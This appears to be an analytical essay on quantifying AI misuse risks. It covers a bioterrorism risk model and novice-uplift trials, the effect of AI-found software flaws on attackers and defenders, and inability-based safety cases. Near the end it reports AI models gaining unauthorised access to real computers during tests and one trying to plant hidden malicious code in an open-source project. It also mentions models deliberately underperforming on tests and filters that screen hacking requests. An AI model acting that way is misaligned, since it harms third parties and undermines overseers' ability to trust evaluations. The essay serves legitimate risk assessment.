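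Pausing development costs a company much more, and the company could reasonably want better evidence than METR's interval before doing so. A single number can't serve both purposes well. The policy says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding precautions attached.

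## An estimate of AI-assisted bioterrorism

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI improves, but developers also test what their models could help someone do, and biology is one of the main subjects. Suppose a test finds that another 10% of science graduates can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help. The developer still doesn't know how many deaths to expect, because hardly any of those graduates would want to hurt anybody.

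Righetti (2025) tried to estimate the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI. The model covers one scenario, in which a person acting alone, or nearly alone, engineers a virus that causes an epidemic. It leaves out governments, larger groups and other weapons.

### Six inputs and two tests

The model multiplies six inputs: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory (including the police), the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack "takes off" and kills at least 10,000 people, and the number of deaths if it does.

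Righetti considers two tests that a future AI system might pass. It passes the first if a randomised trial finds that it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It passes the second if a panel of national-security judges gives a satisfactory rating to the attack plans that graduates write with its help. The arrows show what Righetti changes if AI passes both.

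| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% or 33% | 26% or 33% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of taking off | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

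Only the ten-point rise comes directly from the tests. Righetti doubles the willingness of the two larger groups, reasoning that more people will attempt something that looks achievable. The second test is about success outside the laboratory, but Righetti leaves that estimate unchanged, assuming that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of people who got that far only with AI.

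The evidence is best for the first and last inputs, the number of potential attackers and the number of deaths. Righetti estimated the first by scaling American data on degrees and wealth up to the world, and the second from past epidemics. Even so, the death estimate depends heavily on the largest epidemics. Most of the historical averages fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill over 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

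For other inputs, Righetti relied on *reference classes*, sets of past events that seem comparable. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. Righetti used these rates as lower and upper bounds on success outside the laboratory, a range of 6% to 78%.

Willingness to try is even harder to estimate. Case studies suggest that about two science graduates in 30 years might have pursued such a weapon if they had been able to, which is 0.01 per million people a year. The rate of assassination attempts on presidents gives 0.1. Righetti's figure of 0.03 is about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters in a survey often gave much higher rates, though Righetti thought some of these came from misreading the question.

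### The sevenfold increase

Righetti ran the model 100,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. The main figures are medians of these runs, and the brackets show 90% ranges. Multiplying the central inputs won't reproduce the medians. The double entries above appear because two of the report's tables give different figures for success outside the laboratory.

| Result | Without the AI | With the AI |
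|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack.

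With E for the chance that an attack takes off and D for the deaths if it does,

deaths with AI ÷ deaths without AI = (attacks with AI × E × D) ÷ (attacks without AI × E × D)

AI changes neither E nor D in this scenario, so both cancel in the ratio, which depends only on how many more attacks get as far as releasing a virus. Errors in E or D would still change the absolute figures.

| Deaths per epidemic | Yearly deaths without AI | Yearly deaths with AI | Ratio | Added yearly cost |
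|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 200 | 1,400 | 7 | $10 billion |
| 2.5 million | 2,000 | 14,000 | 7 | $100 billion |
| 25 million | 20,000 | 140,000 | 7 | $1 trillion |

The last column uses a value of about $8.75 million per life, a figure from the US emergency agency FEMA. An error in the 20% chance of taking off would have the same effect, but that estimate can be at most five times too low because a probability can't exceed 100%.

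Righetti compares the added cost with $100 billion, which the report treats as the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The central estimate is almost exactly at that threshold, so any sizeable error could change whether AI crosses it. Righetti's range for the added cost is $10 billion to $1 trillion. The threshold is also imprecise, because the framework's wording, as Righetti quotes it, is "hundreds of billions of dollars" or the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

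If that definition applies to an event rather than to a yearly average, the conclusion is much less likely to be wrong. Every epidemic in the model kills at least 10,000 people, so each would count as severe even if the 2.5 million estimate were a hundred times too high. A developer could conclude that the harm is severe without knowing how many people an epidemic would kill, but would still need the probability of an epidemic to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

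The medians are probably too low for weighing costs against benefits, which requires the mean, as with Carlsmith's premises. A few very bad cases raise the mean. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve), the published ranges imply means about four times the medians and an added cost above $400 billion. The means would be lower if the model rules out the largest epidemics. The ratio would still be about seven.

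### When the ratio moves

The cancellation works only if E and D are the same for every kind of attacker. The median reviewer of Righetti's report thought that the chance of an attack taking off varied between the groups, and one reviewer thought biology PhDs could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates. In this scenario, AI doubles the PhDs' laboratory success and changes nothing else about them, so if they caused nearly all the deaths, AI would only about double the total, however many graduates it helped.

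The estimate also depends on the assumed increase in willingness to try. The risk from PhDs only doubles, so they can account for at most two of the seven parts of the new risk. The rest comes from the groups whose willingness Righetti doubled. Without that doubling, the ratio would fall to roughly 3.5 to 4.5. Several reviewers thought the assumption too speculative to adopt.

In a second scenario, AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses. Righetti then raises the chance of a virus taking off to 30% and the deaths per epidemic to 10 million, so neither cancels out of the comparison with the original estimate. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000, or 26 times the original figure.

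Changing one input at a time would again miss the worst combinations. If only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year, and if only their willingness rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### What reviewers and other forecasters thought

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on it, paid them, and showed them a draft with the reasoning behind each input. They gave their own ranges for the inputs and then an overall estimate, which could differ from what the inputs implied.

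| Median estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.0% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

Righetti considers these estimates close, and they are, compared with the width of the ranges. But they imply very different amounts of added risk from AI. The experts' medians imply 2,000 extra deaths a year, worth about $18 billion, and a ratio of 1.4. That ratio is unreliable because it comes from so few people and from a separate median for each question. Still, it shows that the reviewers' answers don't support the sevenfold increase in the way they support the general size of the risk.

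The reviewers disagreed far more than the medians suggest, and some gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap. Several thought technical education made people less likely to turn to terrorism, and others thought the opposite. The uncertainty also grew with each step. The reviewers' median range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

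In Righetti's model, most of the uncertainty comes from how many biology PhDs would attempt an attack and how bad the worst epidemics could be. Righetti expects the number of PhDs to be especially hard to narrow down, because public records miss attempts that failed or that the police kept quiet. Public records show about one American case involving the poison ricin every three years, but some experts believed there were more than ten a year. Correcting an undercount of that size would multiply the expected deaths by 30, but it wouldn't change the ratio if the undercount were the same for every group.

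Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked a larger group of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. This fivefold increase only weakly confirms Righetti's sevenfold one, because the two studies aren't independent by Levins's standard. Righetti worked on both and used the survey to set several inputs in the other.

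Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied a risk of 1.5%. But when the institute later put a similar question to 77 other forecasters, their median was 0.3%. Because these were different people, the gap doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, but people may react less to a real test result than they predict they will when it is hypothetical.

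### Novices in a laboratory

Experiments can measure laboratory success more directly than the estimate's other inputs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, with Righetti as a senior author) reports a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the novices worked without instruction on hands-on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. Staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. Earlier public trials of this kind of work had involved at most ten people.

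Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI users still got further on nearly every step. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

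The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but it does give evidence about Righetti's threshold. By a standard approximation, the true difference between the groups was between 10 percentage points in favour of the internet and 7 in favour of AI, so Righetti's assumed ten-point gain is unlikely for those models. That gain would also multiply graduates' success by eleven, from 1% to 11%, which is far above a factor of 2.62. However, the trial can't replace the 1% baseline, because it supplied the laboratory and materials, and its tasks were simpler than the real procedure.

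AI helped much more with tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy on such tasks rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. This is only partial evidence about laboratory success, since someone with a good plan still has to carry it out. Science graduates may also gain more than complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

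The laboratory result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

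### Whether other barriers matter more

Sceptics question how strong the evidence is that AI would help bioterrorists, and how much that help would matter. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in their methods. Many biologists add that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice. Lack of motivation may be an even greater barrier. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, easier weapons are available, and a contagious disease could kill the attacker's own side. Righetti estimates that only 8% of those willing to spend a month trying to build a biological weapon would persist for a year, so AI would have to help novices succeed within months to have much effect.

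These barriers are good reasons to expect a small absolute risk, and Righetti's model includes most of them. But a barrier that stops 99% of attackers both with and without AI leaves the ratio at seven. A barrier reduces the ratio only if it stops a larger share of the people AI has helped than of those who were already capable. Lack of persistence or skill outside the laboratory might well do that.

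The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study seem to have expected something similar. If a future trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate would therefore only slightly more than double the estimated risk. Part of the reason may be that their question also covered accidental leaks, which better advice for novices wouldn't make five times as common.

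The reply about tacit knowledge has become stronger since the trial ended. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined participants' conversations with the AI models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some failures that looked like the result of participants' poor manual skill were therefore failures of the AI, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. That is a good reason not to apply the 1.4-fold estimate to current models, but it would take another trial to establish whether novices using them would reach the ten-point threshold.

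Trials have trouble keeping up with new models, as Righetti explained in a 2026 article for METR. Four new leading models came out while this trial was running. Righetti recommends a trial about every six months and wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that the safeguards are needed.

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on the absolute risk, but a cheap one can be worth it even if the risk is greatly overestimated. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. If the same share applied to Righetti's scenario, they would save about $9 billion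 a year at the bottom of the range for the added cost and about $90 billion at the central estimate. Safeguards that cost $1 billion a year would be worth it in both cases, but a restriction on research that cost $50 billion would be worth it only in the second.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can start with the cheap safeguards and tighten them if the next trial finds a larger effect. It can't tighten them once it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Estimating the absolute risk correctly beforehand therefore matters much more for the decision to publish.

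## AI-found software flaws, which help attackers and defenders

In Righetti's model, every effect of AI raises the risk, so the dispute is about how much. With software flaws, it's unclear even whether AI raises or lowers the risk. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help attackers exploit it and help maintainers repair it, and both happened in 2026. As in the earlier example of a good effect of 10 and a bad effect of 9, we can understand both mechanisms without knowing which effect is larger. That depends mainly on whether the repair or the attack comes first. A developer can skip the comparison only if its model can't find serious flaws at all, which is the claim made in some safety cases.

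### How fast repairs have to be

Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws and the finder publishes them. Without publication, attackers would eventually have found and used 3% of them, or 30. After publication, attackers use 1% of the unrepaired flaws each month, or about 10. If every repair takes one month, attackers use 10 flaws instead of 30, so publication has helped. If every repair takes six months, they use about 60, and it has done harm. The two effects balance at three months:

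break-even repair time = share attackers would have used anyway ÷ share they use per month after publication

The repair time must include the time users take to install the fix, because a patch protects only the computers that have it. AI can change both shares in the formula. These figures are also invented.

| What AI does for attackers | Would have used anyway | Use per month after publication | Break-even repair time |
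|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 1% | 3 months |
| Turns published flaws into attacks three times as fast | 3% | 3% | 1 month |
| Finds hidden flaws three times as often | 9% | 1% | 9 months |
| Both | 9% | 3% | 3 months |

Publishing software flaws isn't always a worse idea when attackers have better AI. If the attackers would soon have found the flaws themselves, keeping them secret protects less.

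Finding 10,000 flaws instead of 1,000 makes the gain or loss ten times as large, but it can't turn one into the other unless the extra reports slow down repairs. That may well happen, because maintainers have limited time.

### SaferAI's model of the attackers

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to estimate the harmful effect. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that such an estimate needs a causal scenario to give a complete picture of the risk, and figures to support decisions about trade-offs.

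Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. For each kind of attack,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 20%, the damage roughly doubles.

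The chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step, because an attack succeeds only if every step does. The team divides the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and taking data out.

The baseline values describe attackers who get no real help from AI. The team takes these values from incident reports, official statistics and case studies. A specialist then reviews each model. To test this kind of review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one specialist, who objected to all three.

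To estimate the AI-assisted values, the team picks problems of increasing difficulty from a test of hacking ability. For each problem, it asks experts what each factor would become if attackers had full use of an AI that could solve problems only up to that level. Experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and then revise them. A Monte Carlo simulation draws values from the ranges, using only one expert's values in each run. This avoids mixing different people's answers, which lowered the mean in Froolow's simulation.

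### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by leading states. With the best AI of late 2025, the expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine, with the largest increase for phishing. A hypothetical AI that could solve everything in the paper's two tests would raise the expected damage further.

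In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the expected damage fell. One reason was a judgement that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. Another was how the estimates were made. Human experts estimated the AI-assisted values for only one kind of attack, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated them for the other eight. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Removing a range's long upper tail lowers its mean, even if the most likely value stays the same. So for these two attacks, even the direction of the change may come from how the language model set its ranges.

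All four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on one would still leave a wide range of results. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%.

The language model's estimates have been properly compared with people's only once, for ransomware against small businesses. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team invited agreed to estimate this case. Claude, playing five imaginary specialists, came within 6% of the experts' probabilities on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than theirs. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. Claude's and the experts' estimates of how much AI raises the total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in places. A human specialist also checked all of Claude's values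 for plausibility, but there was too little data on damage from AI-assisted attacks to test the totals.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and consider the results more useful for ranking risks and judging direction. The results are a reasonable guide to the direction of AI's effect on attackers. But the models leave out how defenders would respond, because Murray and colleagues think attackers will probably adopt AI sooner, so the results can't show the direction of the overall effect. In the example with the 100 gangs, a defence that halved the chance of success at one necessary step would cancel nearly all of the increase.

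### Twice as many recorded flaws

The 2026 figures cover both attackers and defenders, though not very well. Reported software flaws usually get a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

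At a steady share of 1.4%, attackers exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,370 of 97,664, roughly twice as many. The share would have had to halve for the number of exploited flaws to stay level.

Other counts of exploited flaws have risen by less. Google reported 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The American cybersecurity agency CISA has added 324 flaws this year to its list of those it has confirmed attackers are using, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

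| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 103% |
| Exploited flaws, at 1.4% of those | 670 | 1,370 | 103% |
| Exploited flaws, Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | 67% at a yearly rate |
| Exploited flaws, CISA's list | 224 | 324 by 27 November | 45% |

*There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Cisco's security research unit Talos, compares a 105% rise in recorded flaws with a 37% rise on CISA's list of exploited flaws. By that measure, the exploited share fell by about a third. Google's figure for the growth in exploitation is much higher, at almost 100%, as reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026).

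All of these counts have risen, so only the size of the increase depends on which count is best. That size could still change, because attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws recorded this autumn.

### Whether the counts measure harm

The number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of harm. A flaw may have existed in a program for decades before somebody recorded it, and the record often comes out with the repair. Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, adds that 85 of October's flaws were critical and that attackers had already exploited one of the 1,415. Microsoft's customers are probably safer after a month with 14 times the usual number of repairs, as long as they install them. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means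 little*, similarly objects to judging an update by the number of bugs it fixes, since some are much easier to exploit than others.

The number of exploited flaws is a better measure, but still a rough one, because it could fall in a year when the damage rises. An AI agent built by a security firm found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Greig reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days of its publication, and five more within seven days. That flaw adds one to the count, the same as a flaw that a single attacker uses once. Attackers also had immense success with a single flaw in Log4j, a piece of code that nearly every organisation had somewhere in its systems.

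Murray and colleagues suggest checking risk models against yearly damage figures. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the figures don't change, its inputs or structure need review. None of the 2026 flaw counts can be used for this check, because the models predict damage in dollars.

The counts also leave out the attacks that repairs prevented. In the example with 1,000 flaws, we'd see the 10 that attackers used and miss the 30 they would have used without the repairs. The heart-drug trial had a placebo group to show what would have happened without the drug, but we have no similar comparison group for software.

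### How many flaws anyone has fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, provides some evidence on repairs. It gives selected companies and open-source groups access to the Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and records them in a public ledger. On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 of these flaws as fixed.

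VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares those 217 with Anthropic's 37,966 findings. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that these are candidates the AI produced, and that outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them. Maintainers can't repair a flaw nobody has reported to them, so the 5,087 that Anthropic had disclosed are a fairer comparison. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) put confirmed repairs higher, at 629.

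| Fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 | 5,087 reported flaws | 4.3% |
| 629 | 5,087 reported flaws | 12% |

VulnCheck also found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. If maintainers kept that pace and received no new reports, they would need more than 50 years to finish. At the pace implied by 629 repairs in about seven months, they would need about four years. The 50-year estimate probably reflects slow record-keeping more than slow repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also excludes what Glasswing's partners fix privately in their own products.

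Even the more hopeful estimate is very slow, and the volume of reports seems to be part of the reason. Dontje thinks large companies can cope for now but that open-source projects are getting flooded. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one of Anthropic's scanners as not being real vulnerabilities. Reviewing those 19 left less time for the rest. On balance, AI could easily help Microsoft's software and hurt a library maintained by two volunteers.

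Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's wait between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 for more serious flaws and 45 for others. A serious flaw that takes 60 days to repair will now be public for a month before the repair, whereas the old rule would have kept it unpublished until a month after. The change makes sense if a deadline speeds maintainers up, or if attackers would find the flaw within those weeks anyway, but otherwise it gives attackers a month to exploit the flaw before it is repaired.

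### The long run and the transition

Dontje expects the surge to end because the amount of old code is limited. People are using AI to find flaws that built up over decades, and developers can use similar tools to check new code before releasing it. Once the old flaws are repaired, attackers with equally good AI would find far fewer flaws to exploit.

Hidden flaws run out only if maintainers repair them faster than developers add new ones. Suppose the world's software contains 100,000 hidden flaws and maintainers repair 3,000 a month. If developers add 1,000 a month, the flaws run out after 50 months. If they add 2,500, it takes 200 months, and if they add 3,000, the flaws never run out. The argument depends on the difference between these two rates, and nobody has measured either well.

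Some early evidence favours defenders. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher who thinks AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, whereas a share of 1.4% would suggest about six. But these numbers are small, and the flaws are recent.

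The argument that attackers gain during the transition starts with patches, which reveal what was wrong with the old version and which many users take weeks to install. Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in exploitation to attackers quickly using flaws that were already public, rather than to a large number of unknown ones. They think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch. If an attack is ready in four days, as with BeyondTrust, an organisation that installs patches once a month can be exposed for more than three weeks, while one that installs them within three days is safe from that attack. The argument therefore assumes that organisations will keep taking longer to install patches than attackers take to turn them into attacks, which is true of most organisations today but could change.

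Both arguments can be right. Suppose attackers exploit 60 more flaws a month during a 50-month transition, and 30 fewer a month afterward. Defenders would need another 100 months to make up the loss. With a ten-month transition, they would need only 20.

Faster repairs help whether AI favours attack or defence, because they reduce the number of flaws attackers can use after publication and shorten the transition. A government or company could therefore pay open-source maintainers to review reports and ship patches without settling that question first.

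Deciding who should have the best flaw-finding models is harder. Restricting them to defenders gives maintainers a head start, but how much that helps depends on the repairs they finish in that time. In October Anthropic widened access to its models for security work, and Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts saw repair as the real bottleneck. To judge whether wider access will help or harm, Anthropic would need to know how long a typical repair takes and how long users then take to install it. Anthropic can't yet get the first figure from its ledger, and the second depends on millions of users.

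## Safety cases that say a model is not capable enough

Some safety cases claim that a model is too weak to help attackers at all, so they don't need to establish whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. This is an *inability argument*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as the argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument doesn't rely on safeguards, so it would still hold if somebody switched off the model's filters.

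### From a harm to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument about hacking. It starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check.

Next, the developer lists the routes to the harm, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one route, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer must test at least the easiest routes, because a model that can't complete those is unlikely to complete harder ones.

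Nobody can safely test a model on a real power grid, so the developer chooses substitute tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model tries to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The tasks should be easier than a real attack, so that failing them implies the model would fail at a real attack too. Passing them is much weaker evidence that the model would succeed at one.

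The developer also needs a limit that the scores must stay below. To set it, the developer can have people with different levels of skill attempt the same tasks without the model. In the power-grid example, the model must not raise the non-expert to the next level up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Finally, the developer tests the model in several ways, both working alone and helping people, and shows that the results stay below the limit.

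This only works for familiar kinds of attack. The developer can't test a model on a kind that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for new kinds after release and take the model offline if necessary. A developer that has published the model's weights can't take it offline.

### How much margin the argument needs

A safety case that says a model is not capable enough is a bounding argument. The exact score doesn't matter as long as the model would stay below the limit even if the tests greatly understated its ability.

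A wide margin doesn't help if the developer has missed a way the model could cause harm. Goemans and colleagues point out that governments keep some methods of attack secret, and that a developer in a hurry to release a model may be tempted to test it on tasks it does badly.

The testers may also fail to bring out everything the model can do, which researchers call poor *elicitation*. An attacker might write better prompts, give the model better tools or train it further, and a state might have a private collection of software flaws to train it on. A model could also do badly on the tests on purpose, though Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be able to do this. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the limit low enough to allow for such errors.

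The margin shrinks as models improve. Suppose the easiest dangerous attack would take an expert 10 hours, and the model can do tasks that take an expert up to 10 minutes, so it falls short by a factor of 60. If better elicitation would let it do tasks four times as long, it would still fall short by a factor of 15, so the argument holds even if the measurement is far off. But if task length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for software tasks, newer models would close a gap of 60 in about 21 months and a gap of 15 in about 14. Once the measured limit reaches two and a half hours, a fourfold error is enough to make the conclusion false.

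### The tests that models stopped failing

Goemans and colleagues named Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, as one possible source of tasks. About 17 months later, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic gave it, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the abilities of leading models.

Tests of autonomy already had the same problem. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes a February passage in which Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of its automated tests. Those tests therefore no longer helped to rule out the next level of autonomy in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't automate research then rested mainly on the staff survey that METR criticised, which covered only 16 people.

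Saturated tests also hide differences between models. Epoch AI reports that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which added to the confusion about their relative abilities. Mythos Preview was in fact much better at turning flaws into working attacks.

The margin by which a model falls short of a dangerous capability can disappear within months. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, so a safety case based on its inability to do this would have looked strong. Anthropic then made the task into a formal test, without some of the browser's usual defences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts.

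Some claims that a model lacked a capability held up longer. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. But it failed in a simulation of an industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox, a sealed-off computer for testing. These failures are weak evidence of inability, because the model's results were still improving when it reached the tests' limit on how much text it could produce.

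By the summer, models had attacked real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests without cyber safeguards. The security blog's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that in ten of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs of one challenge, a model acted against real targets on the internet. The institute ran the challenge with several models, also without the usual safeguards. In the most serious case, the model tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project.

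An inability argument can also fail before anyone knows that a model is dangerous. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the level of hacking ability the company calls "High". The model may have been below that level, but a developer can't claim inability while that is uncertain.

### Measuring the safeguards

The September system card contains both kinds of argument. Anthropic divides hacking ability into two tiers. A Tier 1 model can meaningfully help with known attack methods, while a Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone and develop new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though it was getting closer to Tier 2. So Anthropic could still argue that the model lacked Tier 2 abilities, but it needed safeguards before releasing the model publicly.

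The public version, Fable 5.1, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users. A detector screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic and sends a second model anything that looks related to hacking. The second model helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. If this screening caught every harmful request, Fable 5.1 would give an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

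Anthropic therefore has to measure how often the filters fail. It tested their coverage (the share of harmful requests they catch), and Fable 5.1's filters got the maximum score. As with a model that passes every exercise, the test can't show how the filters would do on harder examples.

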